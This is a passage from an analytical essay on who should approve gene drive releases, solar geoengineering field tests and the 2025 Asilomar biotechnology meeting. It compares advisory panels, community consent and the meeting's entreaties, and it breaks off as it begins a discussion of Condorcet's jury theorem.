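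Think Global Health's proposal for future trials is partly a response to the events in Burkina Faso. National authorities would define the question and approve the work, and independent African-led groups would run the trials with regulators, ethicists and community representatives. The developers would supply the mosquitoes and the safety data, but would not lead the publicity or judge the results. This would deal with the suspicion that a foreign-funded project was assessing itself. It would do less to prevent national leaders from changing their minds, since the Burkinabè release already had national authorisation.

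In practice, ordinary people have the weakest claim to decide. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* suggested in 2022 that the African public might get the final say. An essay about Uganda, *On the question of gene drives, “Africa will have the ultimate say”*, asks whether people there know they are being asked.

International bodies have set conditions on releases but have not given anyone a veto. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity declined to adopt the moratorium that campaigners wanted. Besides their qualified call for local consent, they agreed that governments should consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with safeguards in place. In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted a policy on synthetic biology, which does not bind governments,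 and voted down a proposed moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. The United States has never joined the convention, so its conditions would not apply to a release on Nantucket.

### Can one village agree for others?

The National Academies' definition of a community includes everyone who lives within a biologically relevant distance of a release, such as the distance a mosquito can fly. This definition works well for the male mosquitoes released in Souroukoudingan, because they were few, their genetic change would have died out, and the people most likely to encounter their offspring lived in or near the village. If the village made its decision fairly, it had a good claim to decide on the release.

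The definition stops working when the organism carries a drive that can spread without limit. Each generation of mosquitoes carries the drive a little further, so the community eventually includes everyone who lives where the species does. Buchthal and colleagues note that a natural genetic element spread to every wild population of one fruit fly species, on six continents, in the mid-twentieth century. Burkina Faso is landlocked and has six neighbours, so a successful drive would almost certainly leave the country. A village that agreed to its release would also be deciding for people in Ghana and Mali who had never heard of the drive.

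Requiring everyone affected to agree would let one village block a measure that might save children across Africa, where most of the roughly 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024 occurred. Refusing a drive, like releasing one, also affects other countries, because infected mosquitoes and people cross borders. But a country that refuses a drive can change its mind the following year, whereas one that releases a drive may be unable to recall it. This is a good reason to require more agreement for a release than for a refusal, though not to give every village a permanent veto.

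A village should be able to refuse a release on its own land. If the drive can spread, the village's agreement is not enough, and the governments of the countries the drive is likely to reach would also have to agree, preferably before the first release. Their agreement would be only as legitimate as the governments themselves, and Burkina Faso's military rulers were not elected. People far from a site can also have a serious claim even if no released organism would reach them, as the Saami objections to a solar geoengineering balloon flight in Sweden showed.

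A village's refusal also has limits. It can keep researchers out, but the altered mosquitoes will still arrive if the next village accepts a drive. The right to refuse promised to Nantucket residents is more effective, because few mice cross the sea and the altered mice would pass on their immunity only by ordinary inheritance. If the islanders regretted a release, they could trap those mice and bring back wild ones.

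Scientists can therefore make consent easier to settle by designing an organism that stays where people have agreed to it. Esvelt's laboratory has done early work on drives that should remain within a town's borders, in consultation with Māori groups in New Zealand, where the target would be other rodents. Such a drive would suit a mainland town with a Lyme problem better than it would suit a malaria programme, because if it cleared one village of mosquitoes, others would soon fly in from the next.

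## What did advisory panels do for solar geoengineering experiments?

Scientists may one day be able to confine a gene drive to a town that has agreed to it, but a country that dimmed the sunlight would change its neighbours' weather whether or not they agreed. The outdoor experiments that universities have proposed so far were tiny by comparison, and their physical effects would have ended close to the site, so reviewers had little difficulty with safety. They found it much harder to decide whether to judge a harmless test by the technology it might lead to.

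### Asilomar again, in 2010

A week-long conference at Asilomar in March 2010 tried to do for climate engineering what the 1975 meeting had done for recombinant DNA. According to *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (Leinen, 2011), the organisers deliberately followed the earlier example and made Paul Berg honorary chair. Leinen developed the conference for the Climate Response Fund, a non-profit. More than 175 people from 15 countries attended, including philosophers, historians, economists, lawyers, business people and members of environmental groups. Some attendees had already spoken against climate engineering. The group was much broader than in 1975, though most participants still had a professional reason to follow the subject.

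The final report, published that November, set out five principles, which KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) lists. Research should aim at the collective benefit of humankind and the environment. Governments should clarify who is responsible for overseeing large experiments. Researchers should work openly and cooperatively, independent assessors should review their progress repeatedly, and the public should take part in planning and oversight. In Leinen's fuller version, the last principle is headed "Public involvement and consent", but the text under it requires only participation and consultation.

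These principles had much less effect than the 1975 agreement. In 1975 biologists had stopped experiments they badly wanted to resume, so they needed to agree on conditions for doing so, whereas in 2010 hardly anyone was waiting to run an outdoor test. *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (Guinnessy, 2010) also cites the journalist Jeff Goodell, who thought the dangers were nowhere near as immediate as in 1975. The principles were also too general to guide individual experiments. The 1975 statement specified what containment a frog-DNA experiment needed, but a researcher who wanted to launch a balloon could not have used the 2010 principles to decide whether to go ahead or whom to ask.

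The new principles also had no funder ready to adopt them, whereas the NIH had been ready in 1975. Leinen left funders and governments to work out whether they could accommodate the principles. The content was not very new, since participants had generally endorsed the "Oxford principles", which the Oxford Martin School says a British academic had recently presented to Parliament. The participants did not vote. The organisers heard comments on a draft statement, issued a final version and then invited people to sign it, according to PR Newswire's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*.

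Before the conference began, some campaigners had complained in an open letter, ETC Group's *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference*, that the organisers wanted to settle how to experiment before "the community of nations and peoples" had decided whether geoengineering was acceptable at all. Benjamin Hurlbut later made the same complaint about embryo editing. The organisers answered that nobody yet knew enough to judge, so more research was essential. That is a good answer if research only informs the decision. The campaigners feared that research would also make deployment more likely, and the conference had no way to settle that disagreement.

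### Britain's balloon test

The first experiment to test the idea of early review was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which Britain's research councils funded in 2010 to study whether particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Most of the project was computer and laboratory work, but the engineers also wanted to pump 150 litres of water up a hose hanging from a balloon one kilometre above a field. They hoped to learn how the wind would move a full-scale pipe 20 kilometres long.

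The councils held back the money for the balloon until a panel had reviewed the plan. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) lists the members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and one person from civil society, whose presence arguably made it a mixed body. Macnaghten, a social scientist, chaired the panel.

The panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. The test had to be safe and comply with regulations. The team had to be able to explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders. It had to describe what the work might lead to and arrange to review this as new information came in. It also needed ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought. The team met the first two criteria, but the panel wanted more work on the other three.

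Evidence on the last criterion came from a public dialogue, which Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) describe in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*. Thirty-two people met for a day and a half in groups in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and said only that the subject was society's response to climate change, so the topic did not attract campaigners or enthusiasts. On the first day, most participants disliked the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere. On the second day, they heard about the balloon and questioned one of its engineers. Almost all were then willing to let the test proceed if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with the technology. Pidgeon and colleagues call this "reluctant acceptance".

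One participant, a member of the public with a day's preparation, thought it could be a waste of money to test a way of delivering particles before anyone knew whether the particles would work. David Keith, one of the best-known scientists in the field, made a similar point in his main criticism. He told the BBC that the real problems with solar geoengineering were environmental risk and who would control it, not cost, and he called the test "a very misguided way to start experimentation". None of the panel's five criteria directly covered whether the test was worth doing.

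The panel accepted the dialogue as enough evidence of public views and told the team to consult organised groups as well. When the team announced the test in September 2011, such groups objected. Several wrote to the British climate minister, arguing that SPICE would distract from cutting emissions and suggest to other countries that Britain was "not negotiating in good faith". Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, notes that scientists and outside observers agreed the test was not particularly risky. But the researchers themselves had called it the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK, and critics treated it as one.

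### A patent and a long wait

In May 2012 the team called off the test. Team leader Matt Watson gave three reasons in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. No international agreement governed such research, and Watson felt that even a small demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. A patent was also in dispute. Both issues would take time to discuss, and postponing the test would amount to cancelling it because the results would be less useful later in the project.

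The patent application covered a balloon or airship that carried particles to the stratosphere. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been an adviser at the workshop that produced the project, had filed it before anyone proposed SPICE. Watson said that most of the team heard the details only a year after the project started, and he saw a potentially significant conflict of interest. Davidson replied that the main funder had known he might have intellectual property and that he had stayed out of the workshop's discussions of SPICE. Cressey reported in *Canceled* that nobody was suggesting improper conduct.

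Pidgeon and colleagues call the patent the main cause of the cancellation. Hunt blamed the funder, saying its review had taken "a very long time" and the team had waited long enough. Peter Cox, who had directed the original workshop, pointed out that the team had never cleared the review, which was reason enough to postpone. These accounts are fairly compatible. The delay left the team too little time to resolve a dispute that it might otherwise have survived, though it is unclear whether the panel would eventually have approved the test.

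None of the panel's criteria covered who would own the technology or profit from it, so a patent fell outside them. The 32 participants in the dialogue, recruited on the street, had barely discussed intellectual property, but several had said, unprompted, that they distrusted commercial interests and wanted society to have some oversight of them. They had identified a weakness in the review, though they could not have discovered the patent. A rule requiring everyone involved to declare patents and similar interests to the panel would have worked better than any change in its membership.

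### Harvard's committee

Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch led the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) at Harvard University. They planned to release particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how the plume behaved. Keith and colleagues estimated that the experiment's effect on the climate would be small compared with that of one airliner flight.

In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee. Its job, according to DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*, was to advise the university's vice provost for research and the researchers on whether the experiment could proceed, and under what conditions. The committee had no model to follow, so it spent much of its time designing its own process. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired or co-chaired it for part of its existence, describes four kinds of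 review in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*:

- a financial review, which covered conflicts of interest
- a review of technical quality and scientific merit
- a legal review
- engagement with society

The first two had the committee review the funding and the value of the science, which the SPICE panel's criteria had left out.

The committee was independent of the research team but expert-only, with members who specialized in public policy, law and science. Sikina Jinnah, a co-chair, is a professor who studies global environmental governance, and Michael Gerrard is a lawyer who works on climate change. Nobody was on the committee because they lived near a launch site or would have to live with a cooler climate. Its *Membership Update* encouraged applications from poorer countries and from "racialized, marginalized, colonized, or underserved groups",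 but the committee also sought professional skills, such as experience in designing public engagement.

In 2021, the researchers planned to fly their balloon in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected to the lack of consultation and to the technology itself. In March the committee recommended suspending the flight until there had been public engagement in Sweden that included Indigenous people, and the flight never took place.

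Shuchi Talati, who later co-chaired the committee, writes in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (Talati, 2024) that Harvard had set it up with an experiment in the United States in mind. An affected-community member appointed in 2019 would probably have come from near an American launch site and would have had no more standing in Sweden than the professors did. A Saami member might have warned the committee much earlier, but a panel can include affected people only when its organizers know who they are. The researchers therefore needed to consult people in Sweden before they chose the site.

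The Saami also objected to what the equipment flight was preparing for, not just to the flight itself, which could hardly have harmed anyone on the ground. Critics of the mosquito project in Burkina Faso had raised the same kind of objection to a harmless release. Specialists cannot answer such an objection with a safety review, however careful.

### How SCoPEx ended

The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. On 18 March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, and the committee published its final report and disbanded. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Shaw and Stock, two Harvard vice provosts, called the committee's work a valuable model. They said the university would keep studying solar geoengineering and expected the balloon platform to be used for unrelated research.

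In almost five years, the committee never had to give a final verdict on the experiment. According to UC Santa Cruz, Jinnah and some other members would have wanted more work on public engagement before recommending that it go ahead. Under their guidelines, researchers should start engagement as early as possible and include social scientists while still designing the experiment. They should not assume they know what a community will worry about, and they should be able to change their plans in response to its concerns.

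In its closing statement, which Lockley (2024) forwarded in *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee also asked Harvard to set clear criteria for any launch and to consult local people before any flight of the platform, with no exception for flights without particles. It asked the university to set up a governance process again if it resumed solar geoengineering research.

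Ten members reflected on the experience in Science that August, describing the committee's framework and the tensions that arose in applying it (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). Bedsworth, one of the ten, argued that governance has to begin with the research, but SCoPEx had been under way for several years before the committee existed. Outsiders therefore saw the committee as an afterthought or, at worst, as a device to justify the project, and its members could not influence choices the research team had already made. Bedsworth added that the committee and the team never settled who should lead the public engagement, and wanted research teams to have as much expertise in social science as in engineering so that they could act on the advice they received.

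These lessons concern timing and staffing, and the ten members would naturally look for faults that a better process could fix. But Bedsworth concedes that "the societal engagement never took place" and that the process was messy and slow.

### Can anyone govern such experiments?

Talati reports that people who want faster research and people who want none have both concluded from SCoPEx that governance cannot work for small, early experiments. The first group infers that scientists don't need special oversight, and the second that the experiments shouldn't happen. Talati completely disagrees and regards the committee's guidance as a foundation for later bodies, although some of it was never used.

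The Swedish episode partly supports Talati's view. The committee advised against a flight that its planners had not discussed with local people, and the flight did not happen. Preventing such flights is one purpose of oversight. But neither the SPICE review nor Harvard's ended in approval, so the evidence so far shows only that such reviews can stop experiments. A scientist could reasonably hesitate to spend years on that kind of process.

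Some scientists have tried to avoid the problem with size limits. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson proposed banning experiments above an upper limit and letting those below a lower one proceed freely. Stilgoe objects that a limit based on physical effects would have let SPICE through without addressing the reasons people opposed it. Macnaghten drew much the same lesson from chairing the SPICE panel. They are right about the opposition, but if everyone whom full-scale geoengineering might affect had to approve each test, even one using two baths of water could not go ahead. Regulators can at least use a size limit to decide which tests need a full environmental review, and leave the argument about the technology's future to a parliament.

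Macnaghten goes further and asks whether solar geoengineering is governable at all. He ran seven discussion groups with members of the public in 2012, and participants suspected that nobody would know the effects until someone deployed the technology. Their acceptance depended on several conditions, including that research could foresee the side effects and that democracies could accommodate a technology nobody can opt out of. Macnaghten doubts the real world would meet these conditions. His doubt is a serious argument against deployment but a weaker one against a small experiment, which might supply some of the knowledge participants thought was missing. The argument against experiments would be stronger if each one really does make deployment harder to stop.

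### A city hears about it from the newspaper

In Alameda, California, researchers began an experiment without a public review of this kind. On six days in March and April 2024, a University of Washington team sprayed salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They were studying marine cloud brightening, a form of solar geoengineering that would use sea salt to make clouds reflect more sunlight. Each spray lasted less than three minutes. The researchers believed they needed no permits and assumed that the museum's arrangements with the city covered their work.

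The city owned the pier, and its officials faulted the researchers for announcing the experiment in the New York Times before telling them. The mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, told the team, "You didn't start out on the right foot" (Begert 2024, *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment*). In May, the city asked the researchers to pause because the work violated the museum's lease, and it hired consultants to assess the risks.

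The consultants found "little to no risk" to the community or wildlife, Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports. City staff drafted conditions for resuming the spraying, such as air monitors, limited hours and written confirmation from regulators. The five council members still voted unanimously to end it, after midnight on 5 June. According to City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024), they wanted more analysis of health effects and had other concerns, including the lack of notice, the failure to contact air and water regulators, and how close the spraying was to the public, especially young people. One member, Malia Vella, thought approving the work after the fact would reward the researchers for not disclosing it.

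Unlike the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, Alameda's council did not have a board of residents question the scientists before it decided. On the first night it had a list of safeguards that no group of residents had examined, so its members had to either trust a team that had already surprised them or say no. A residents' board might still have rejected the experiment, since most people who spoke at the meeting opposed it, but the board would have had time to check whether the health worries were justified.

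Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder, tried to avoid such surprises in its own programme. In May 2025 it announced climate cooling projects that included some small outdoor experiments. It said no outdoor experiment would start until the researchers had published an environmental assessment and consulted local people. It also appointed an oversight committee. The agency can withhold money, as the SPICE funders could, which gives it more power to enforce its conditions than Harvard's committee had.

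### Does oversight favour private firms?

Bedsworth fears that scientists will respond to what happened in Sweden and Alameda by becoming more secretive. A lead investigator on SCoPEx has already said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". If universities that publish their plans attract protests while companies that say nothing carry on, oversight will penalise the researchers who least need it.

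Companies can avoid review by advisory panels. Harvard's committee had authority only at Harvard, and the SPICE panel could stop only work funded by the research councils. In 2022 the American startup Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments, but only after the launch. The ban affected every other researcher who might have wanted to work in Mexico. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that both states and private companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind.

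It is harder to show that oversight drives work into private hands. No scientist in these cases left a university for a company because of a review, and a firm that hopes to sell cooling has its own reasons not to wait for a committee. But even if no one moves, companies will do a larger share of the outdoor work if review delays universities by several years and does not apply to companies.

The three cancelled projects are weak evidence that openness was the problem. The Alameda council complained about secrecy, and the objectors in Sweden complained about a lack of consultation. Both teams had been fairly open with journalists and other scientists, but people living near the sites learned about the experiments late. The Alameda team skipped the review, and the city still paused its experiment within weeks. A company that owns its launch site could skip review more safely, however, because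 it has no landlord who could stop the experiment.

The fairer way to remove the imbalance is a law that applies to everyone who releases material into the atmosphere for this purpose, whoever pays for it, much as Cambridge's recombinant DNA law has covered companies as well as universities since 1981. Dropping oversight of universities would also remove the imbalance, but it would leave nobody supervised. The organisers of the 2010 conference had asked governments to clarify responsibilities for large experiments. More than a decade later, Jinnah could still say that Harvard had proposed SCoPEx "in a governance desert".

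### Reykjavik, October 2026

By autumn 2026 the field had more money and much more confidence. On 12 and 13 October, Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a programme of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, held the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit in Reykjavik. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reported that more than 250 people from six continents met in private and were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026) said the organisers hoped participants would "align on a shared agenda" for the coming years.

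In ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit*, the organisers described engaging Indigenous leaders, youth networks and organisations from the Global South as "critical for legitimacy", and they offered to pay these participants' travel costs. Yet people from the Global South and from communities vulnerable to climate change were only a small share of those present, according to DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*. Talati, who founded DSG, a non-profit that works on solar geoengineering governance, wrote this account with a colleague, Whitney Peterson. They noted that Reykjavik is expensive and hard to reach for much of the world, so the choice of city had excluded people regardless of who was invited.

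Talati and Peterson also observed that well-funded newcomers were entering the field quickly, and that some people wanted faster research with fewer constraints. DSG's count of who was missing is easier to trust than its impression of people's attitudes, because it exists to promote governance and had co-hosted a session on ethics and transparency, so it was bound to notice such pressure.

A few days earlier, at a much larger meeting in the same city, people at a DSG session had asked who should have authority over such research in the Arctic, whose future was the subject of the meeting, and how communities could influence the research before plans were under way. The Saami had not had that chance in 2021. Talati and Peterson wrote that the discussion at the summit was more about technology and institutions.

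## What did artists and a wider guest list add at Asilomar in 2025?

The organisers of the Reykjavik summit wanted a varied guest list and largely failed to get one. A biotechnology meeting in California had come closer twenty months earlier. From 23 to 26 February 2025, about 300 people gathered for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" at the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, organised it with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Campos told the guests they were there partly to grapple with criticisms of the first meeting.

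### Who came, and what they discussed

The historian Matthew Cobb, who was a guest, describes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) a deliberate effort to include women, social scientists, policymakers, and people from China and the Global South, who had been absent in 1975. The guests included supporters of genetically modified crops from Africa and South America and critics from Europe and the United States. Journalists and artists also attended, as did Indigenous people who wanted control over the use of their regions' genetic resources. About a fifth of the guests were younger researchers, whom the organisers called "Next Generation Leaders".

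The artists and wider guest list made the meeting a mixed body, but ordinary citizens had almost no part in it. Pacific Grove Chamber of Commerce's *Spirit of Asilomar* (2025) invited local people to an afternoon of talks and "artistic interventions" before the "expert meeting". The organisers chose who attended the rest of the event.

Unlike the 1975 conference, which had one subject, the 2025 conference had five themes: dangerous microbes and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells (including mirror life), the release of engineered organisms, and the future of biotechnology in society. The fifth theme covered economic policy, fair access, science communication, Indigenous biotechnology and education, according to Windpress' *The Future of Biotech Governance*.

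Even so, the participants hardly discussed gene drives, the editing of human embryos, or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though the organisers had explicitly highlighted the virus experiments. Critics of gene drives were present, so inviting critics evidently does not ensure that a meeting takes up their subject. The participants simply talked about other things, whereas in 1975 the organisers had kept awkward subjects off the programme.

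### What the artists did

Pigeonwing Dance, a New York company, performed "The Choreography of CRISPR", which turned the mechanics of gene editing into verbs such as twist, fold, cut and replicate. Other artists made scents that evoked the 1970s. In the converted chapel where the 1975 debates took place, a sound installation played recently released tapes of them. Another installation, "IndiGROW", included a flask of glowing, indigo-like dye made by engineered yeast. On the first day, guests could walk to the beach for a ceremony of remembrance and reflection.

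Cobb and Cernea Clark describe what the artists performed and exhibited, but neither mentions an artist who argued for a recommendation or helped to draft one. Some may have done so, since participants could move freely between working groups. On the available evidence, though, the artists gave the other guests something to think about but did not join the deliberations.

Some of the meeting's output took unusual forms. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) presents a video that grew out of a workshop in the Indigenous biotechnology group. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026), a blog post on the two conferences, also mentions AI-simulated debates.

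### Could art help a panel?

Artists might help a panel notice unstated assumptions. IndiGROW, for example, presented engineered organisms as workers that "toil in industrial bioreactors" and die by the trillions for human gain, according to Cernea Clark. It also drew attention to the chemical process they replace, which uses toxic substances that disproportionately harm people in the Global South. A safety committee would ask whether the yeast could escape, but probably not whether people owe anything to yeast or who suffers from the older process.

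A reminder of the past can have a similar effect. Cobb reports that one scientist in 2025 offered to drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbes to show they were safe. This amused the historians, because a researcher in 1975 had said he swallowed his own engineered microbe with no ill effects. A guest who knew about the 1975 claim would be less impressed by the 2025 offer. But a historian could have told that story in two minutes, so the example supports inviting historians more than it supports commissioning an installation.

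Art might also widen the range of futures that a panel considers, by showing what life with a technology could be like. But a vivid scene could sway people whether or not it is likely to come true, and panel members would find it harder to question a dance than an expert witness who exaggerates.

The accounts of Asilomar do not measure whether the art did any of this or trace any recommendation to an artwork. The organisers' own claims are modest. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes the discussions as "energized by art and culture". A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, a biotechnology organisation, counted the dance among the meeting's "light moments". The genome editing summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that May also included artistic performances, as Spiked Media reported, but its organisers had wanted to discuss broad questions for years, so the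 summit cannot show what art adds. A fair test would give several similar groups the same question, show the artwork to half of them, and compare the issues they raised.

### Twenty-seven requests

The meeting ended without a joint statement. Cobb says it soon became clear that even one statement for each theme was not feasible. Participants instead spent about three months drafting and revising separate documents, and the organisers published any that at least 10% of attendees (about 30 people) endorsed. They called these documents "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. Twenty-seven met the threshold, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

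The entreaties vary widely in precision. Cobb considers the one on AI the most detailed. It proposes "data access levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which would sort AI models by the risk they pose. It also calls for screening that could detect harmful molecules designed with AI, including new ones. The working group discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online.

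Still, the 1975 statement was more practical, because it told scientists what containment an experiment needed. The AI entreaty, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, tells developers what kinds of rule the signatories wanted, but its abstract concedes that many possible safeguards "have yet to be developed and/or adequately evaluated".

The entreaty on environmental release lists factors for judging an engineered organism's hazards, how well anyone can measure them, and what might reduce them. It is closer to a checklist than a set of limits. Another entreaty condemns biological weapons, which an international treaty already bans. Yousif Shamoo, a biologist at Rice who worked on the subject, argued that violations of the treaty had made a new condemnation necessary. But condemnation alone has a poor record. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret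 weapons programme when the 1975 conference met, and its affable delegates were involved in it.

One entreaty, quoted in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025), sounds much stricter. Its writers acknowledge that the risks of some experiments far outweigh the benefits, and they want "red lines" that scientists will not cross. But they write that these lines "should be defined", which leaves the hardest part for later, since almost anyone can support a red line before knowing where it is.

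Other entreaties are vaguer still. Two on biotechnology in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals, set out the arguments on both sides and express hope that people can work together. One on human genetic modification calls for an international debate, and Bossu dismisses it as empty. Kong's (2025) personal reflection, *On Trust*, concludes that "what we need most for the future of the field is trust". A regulator could not act on that, though it may be a fair account of what one participant learned.

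### What came of them

The clearest follow-up so far is academic. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) takes up an entreaty on AI that more than 100 researchers had endorsed. Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, who co-wrote the paper, had helped chair the AI theme at Asilomar. In August 2026, Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis that sorts all 27 entreaties into six groups, including data, release and governance.

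The meeting had no clear effect on government policy. The United States barred funding for mirror organisms afterward, but scientists had called for such a ban two months before the meeting. Slides on the National Academies website mention Asilomar's "productive discussion on mirror life" as one event in a series. The meeting may have helped keep attention on the subject, but the campaign had already begun.

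Making Science Public explains the lack of effect with speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things. In 1975 scientists made a promise about their own experiments, and the NIH could turn it into rules for everyone. The blog argues that regulators had nothing equivalent to ratify this time, because the people who signed the entreaties asked others to act and promised nothing themselves.

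The distinction between promises and requests probably matters less than this argument implies. The warning about mirror life was also mostly a request to other people, yet the US government adopted its main demand. A funder can base a rule on a specific request as easily as on a promise. In 1975 the NIH was ready to adopt the scientists' terms, whereas in February 2025 a new US administration was making drastic cuts to research funding, and no agency was ready to adopt the entreaties. Most of the entreaties would also have needed a lot of work before an agency could apply them.

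### How different were the guests?

The harshest account by a participant is *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (Kosmehl, 2025). Naomi Kosmehl attended as one of the younger leaders and works for Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against genetic modification in seeds. Kosmehl writes that most participants effectively worked in biotechnology, and that many of those born abroad had trained in the United States and were based there. People from the Global South attended but did not help to organise or structure the working groups. Some sessions turned to how to lobby ministers and win public trust, and one scientist told Kosmehl, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When someone suggested refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, people laughed politely and one replied that they would then have no projects left.

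Kosmehl does not say how many participants worked in the field, and came with firm views about it. But Cobb, who was much more sympathetic to the meeting, also noticed that few if any people directly criticised the biotechnology industry or its focus on profit. Since two observers with such different attitudes agree on this, it is probably true. Kosmehl's complaint that participants cared little about unintended harm is less convincing, because Cobb reports several hours of discussion about how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms. In the part of that discussion Kosmehl describes, participants began with a framework of "environmental safety levels", and by the last day some wanted to drop "safety" so that the name would also reflect the benefits of releasing organisms.

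The two accounts also differ on Indigenous participants. Cobb describes people who wanted to defend their regions' biodiversity, while in Kosmehl's view the meeting treated them as "owners of natural capital" and so as partners for the industry. Kosmehl adds that Indigenous peoples typically call for strict regulation of biotechnology at United Nations negotiations. If so, the organisers may have chosen participants who were unusually open to the technology. Any panel that picks its own members from affected communities can make the same mistake.

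Critics published an open statement during the meeting challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Campos has some sympathy with the demand for democratic legitimacy. In a 2026 essay he returned to the Cambridge hearings of 1976, where a protester held a sign that read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The guests at Asilomar in 2025 were more varied than in 1975, but the organisers had chosen them, so they represented the public only loosely.

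Abugu (2025), a plant scientist and another of the younger leaders, wrote that the meeting produced "not consensus, but something deeper", an awareness of the human side of science. Abugu left convinced that scientific jargon keeps people out and can hide who holds power. Jonathan Silberg, a biologist at Rice, admitted that some were frustrated by the lack of progress, but called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race".

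The younger leaders seem to have had the most visible influence of the newcomers. Cobb credits them with some of the most combative discussions, on fairness, access and environmental protection. The same concerns also appear in entreaties for community laboratories and new forms of ownership. One of the younger leaders, Wasim Sajjad, worked on the red lines for research on dangerous microbes, according to the Global Young Academy. But most of them were researchers too, so they mainly widened the range of ages and politics among the experts.

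### Why there was no joint statement

The varied membership does not explain the lack of agreement very well. The residents' board in Cambridge was also mixed, and it agreed on detailed rules. Hardly anyone at Asilomar can have been in favour of biological weapons, so the three hundred participants could have issued at least a short joint statement condemning them. Even that condemnation came out as a separate entreaty.

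The breadth of the agenda explains more. Few people know enough about AI models, soil bacteria and Indigenous property rights to endorse detailed proposals on all three. A smaller meeting at Asilomar that November had a single subject, human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports 70 participants, including patient advocates as well as scientists, ethicists and journalists. That meeting led to one brief report, though not everyone there necessarily agreed with it. The guest list also affects the agenda, because people with new concerns bring new subjects. Without the younger researchers and the Indigenous group, the larger meeting's agenda would probably have been narrower.

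The most important difference from 1975 was that nobody had to decide anything. Failure to agree in 1975 would have prolonged the scientists' self-imposed pause, but participants in 2025 could carry on working whether or not they agreed. The 2010 climate engineering conference also had no urgent decision to make, and it too ended with general statements, despite its much narrower agenda.

The 10% rule then removed the remaining pressure to compromise, because a group with 30 supporters could publish its own version without persuading any of the other 270 people. The rule did put minority views on record, unlike the rushed show of hands in 1975. If the organisers had also asked the whole meeting to vote on a few of the most specific proposals, regulators would at least know which ones had broad support.

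## Do theory and experiments favour mixed panels?

Asilomar, Cambridge and the other well-known cases differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate what each panel's members contributed. A mathematical model can hold everything else constant, but only by leaving out most of what happens in a meeting. Researchers have also counted votes on panels that do the same job year after year and run experiments on groups of citizens.

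### The arithmetic of expert panels

The classic argument for trusting a group of competent people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each has the same probability, p, of being right. They are also independent, meaning that one member's mistake does not make another member's mistake more likely. The majority is then right with probability

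P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

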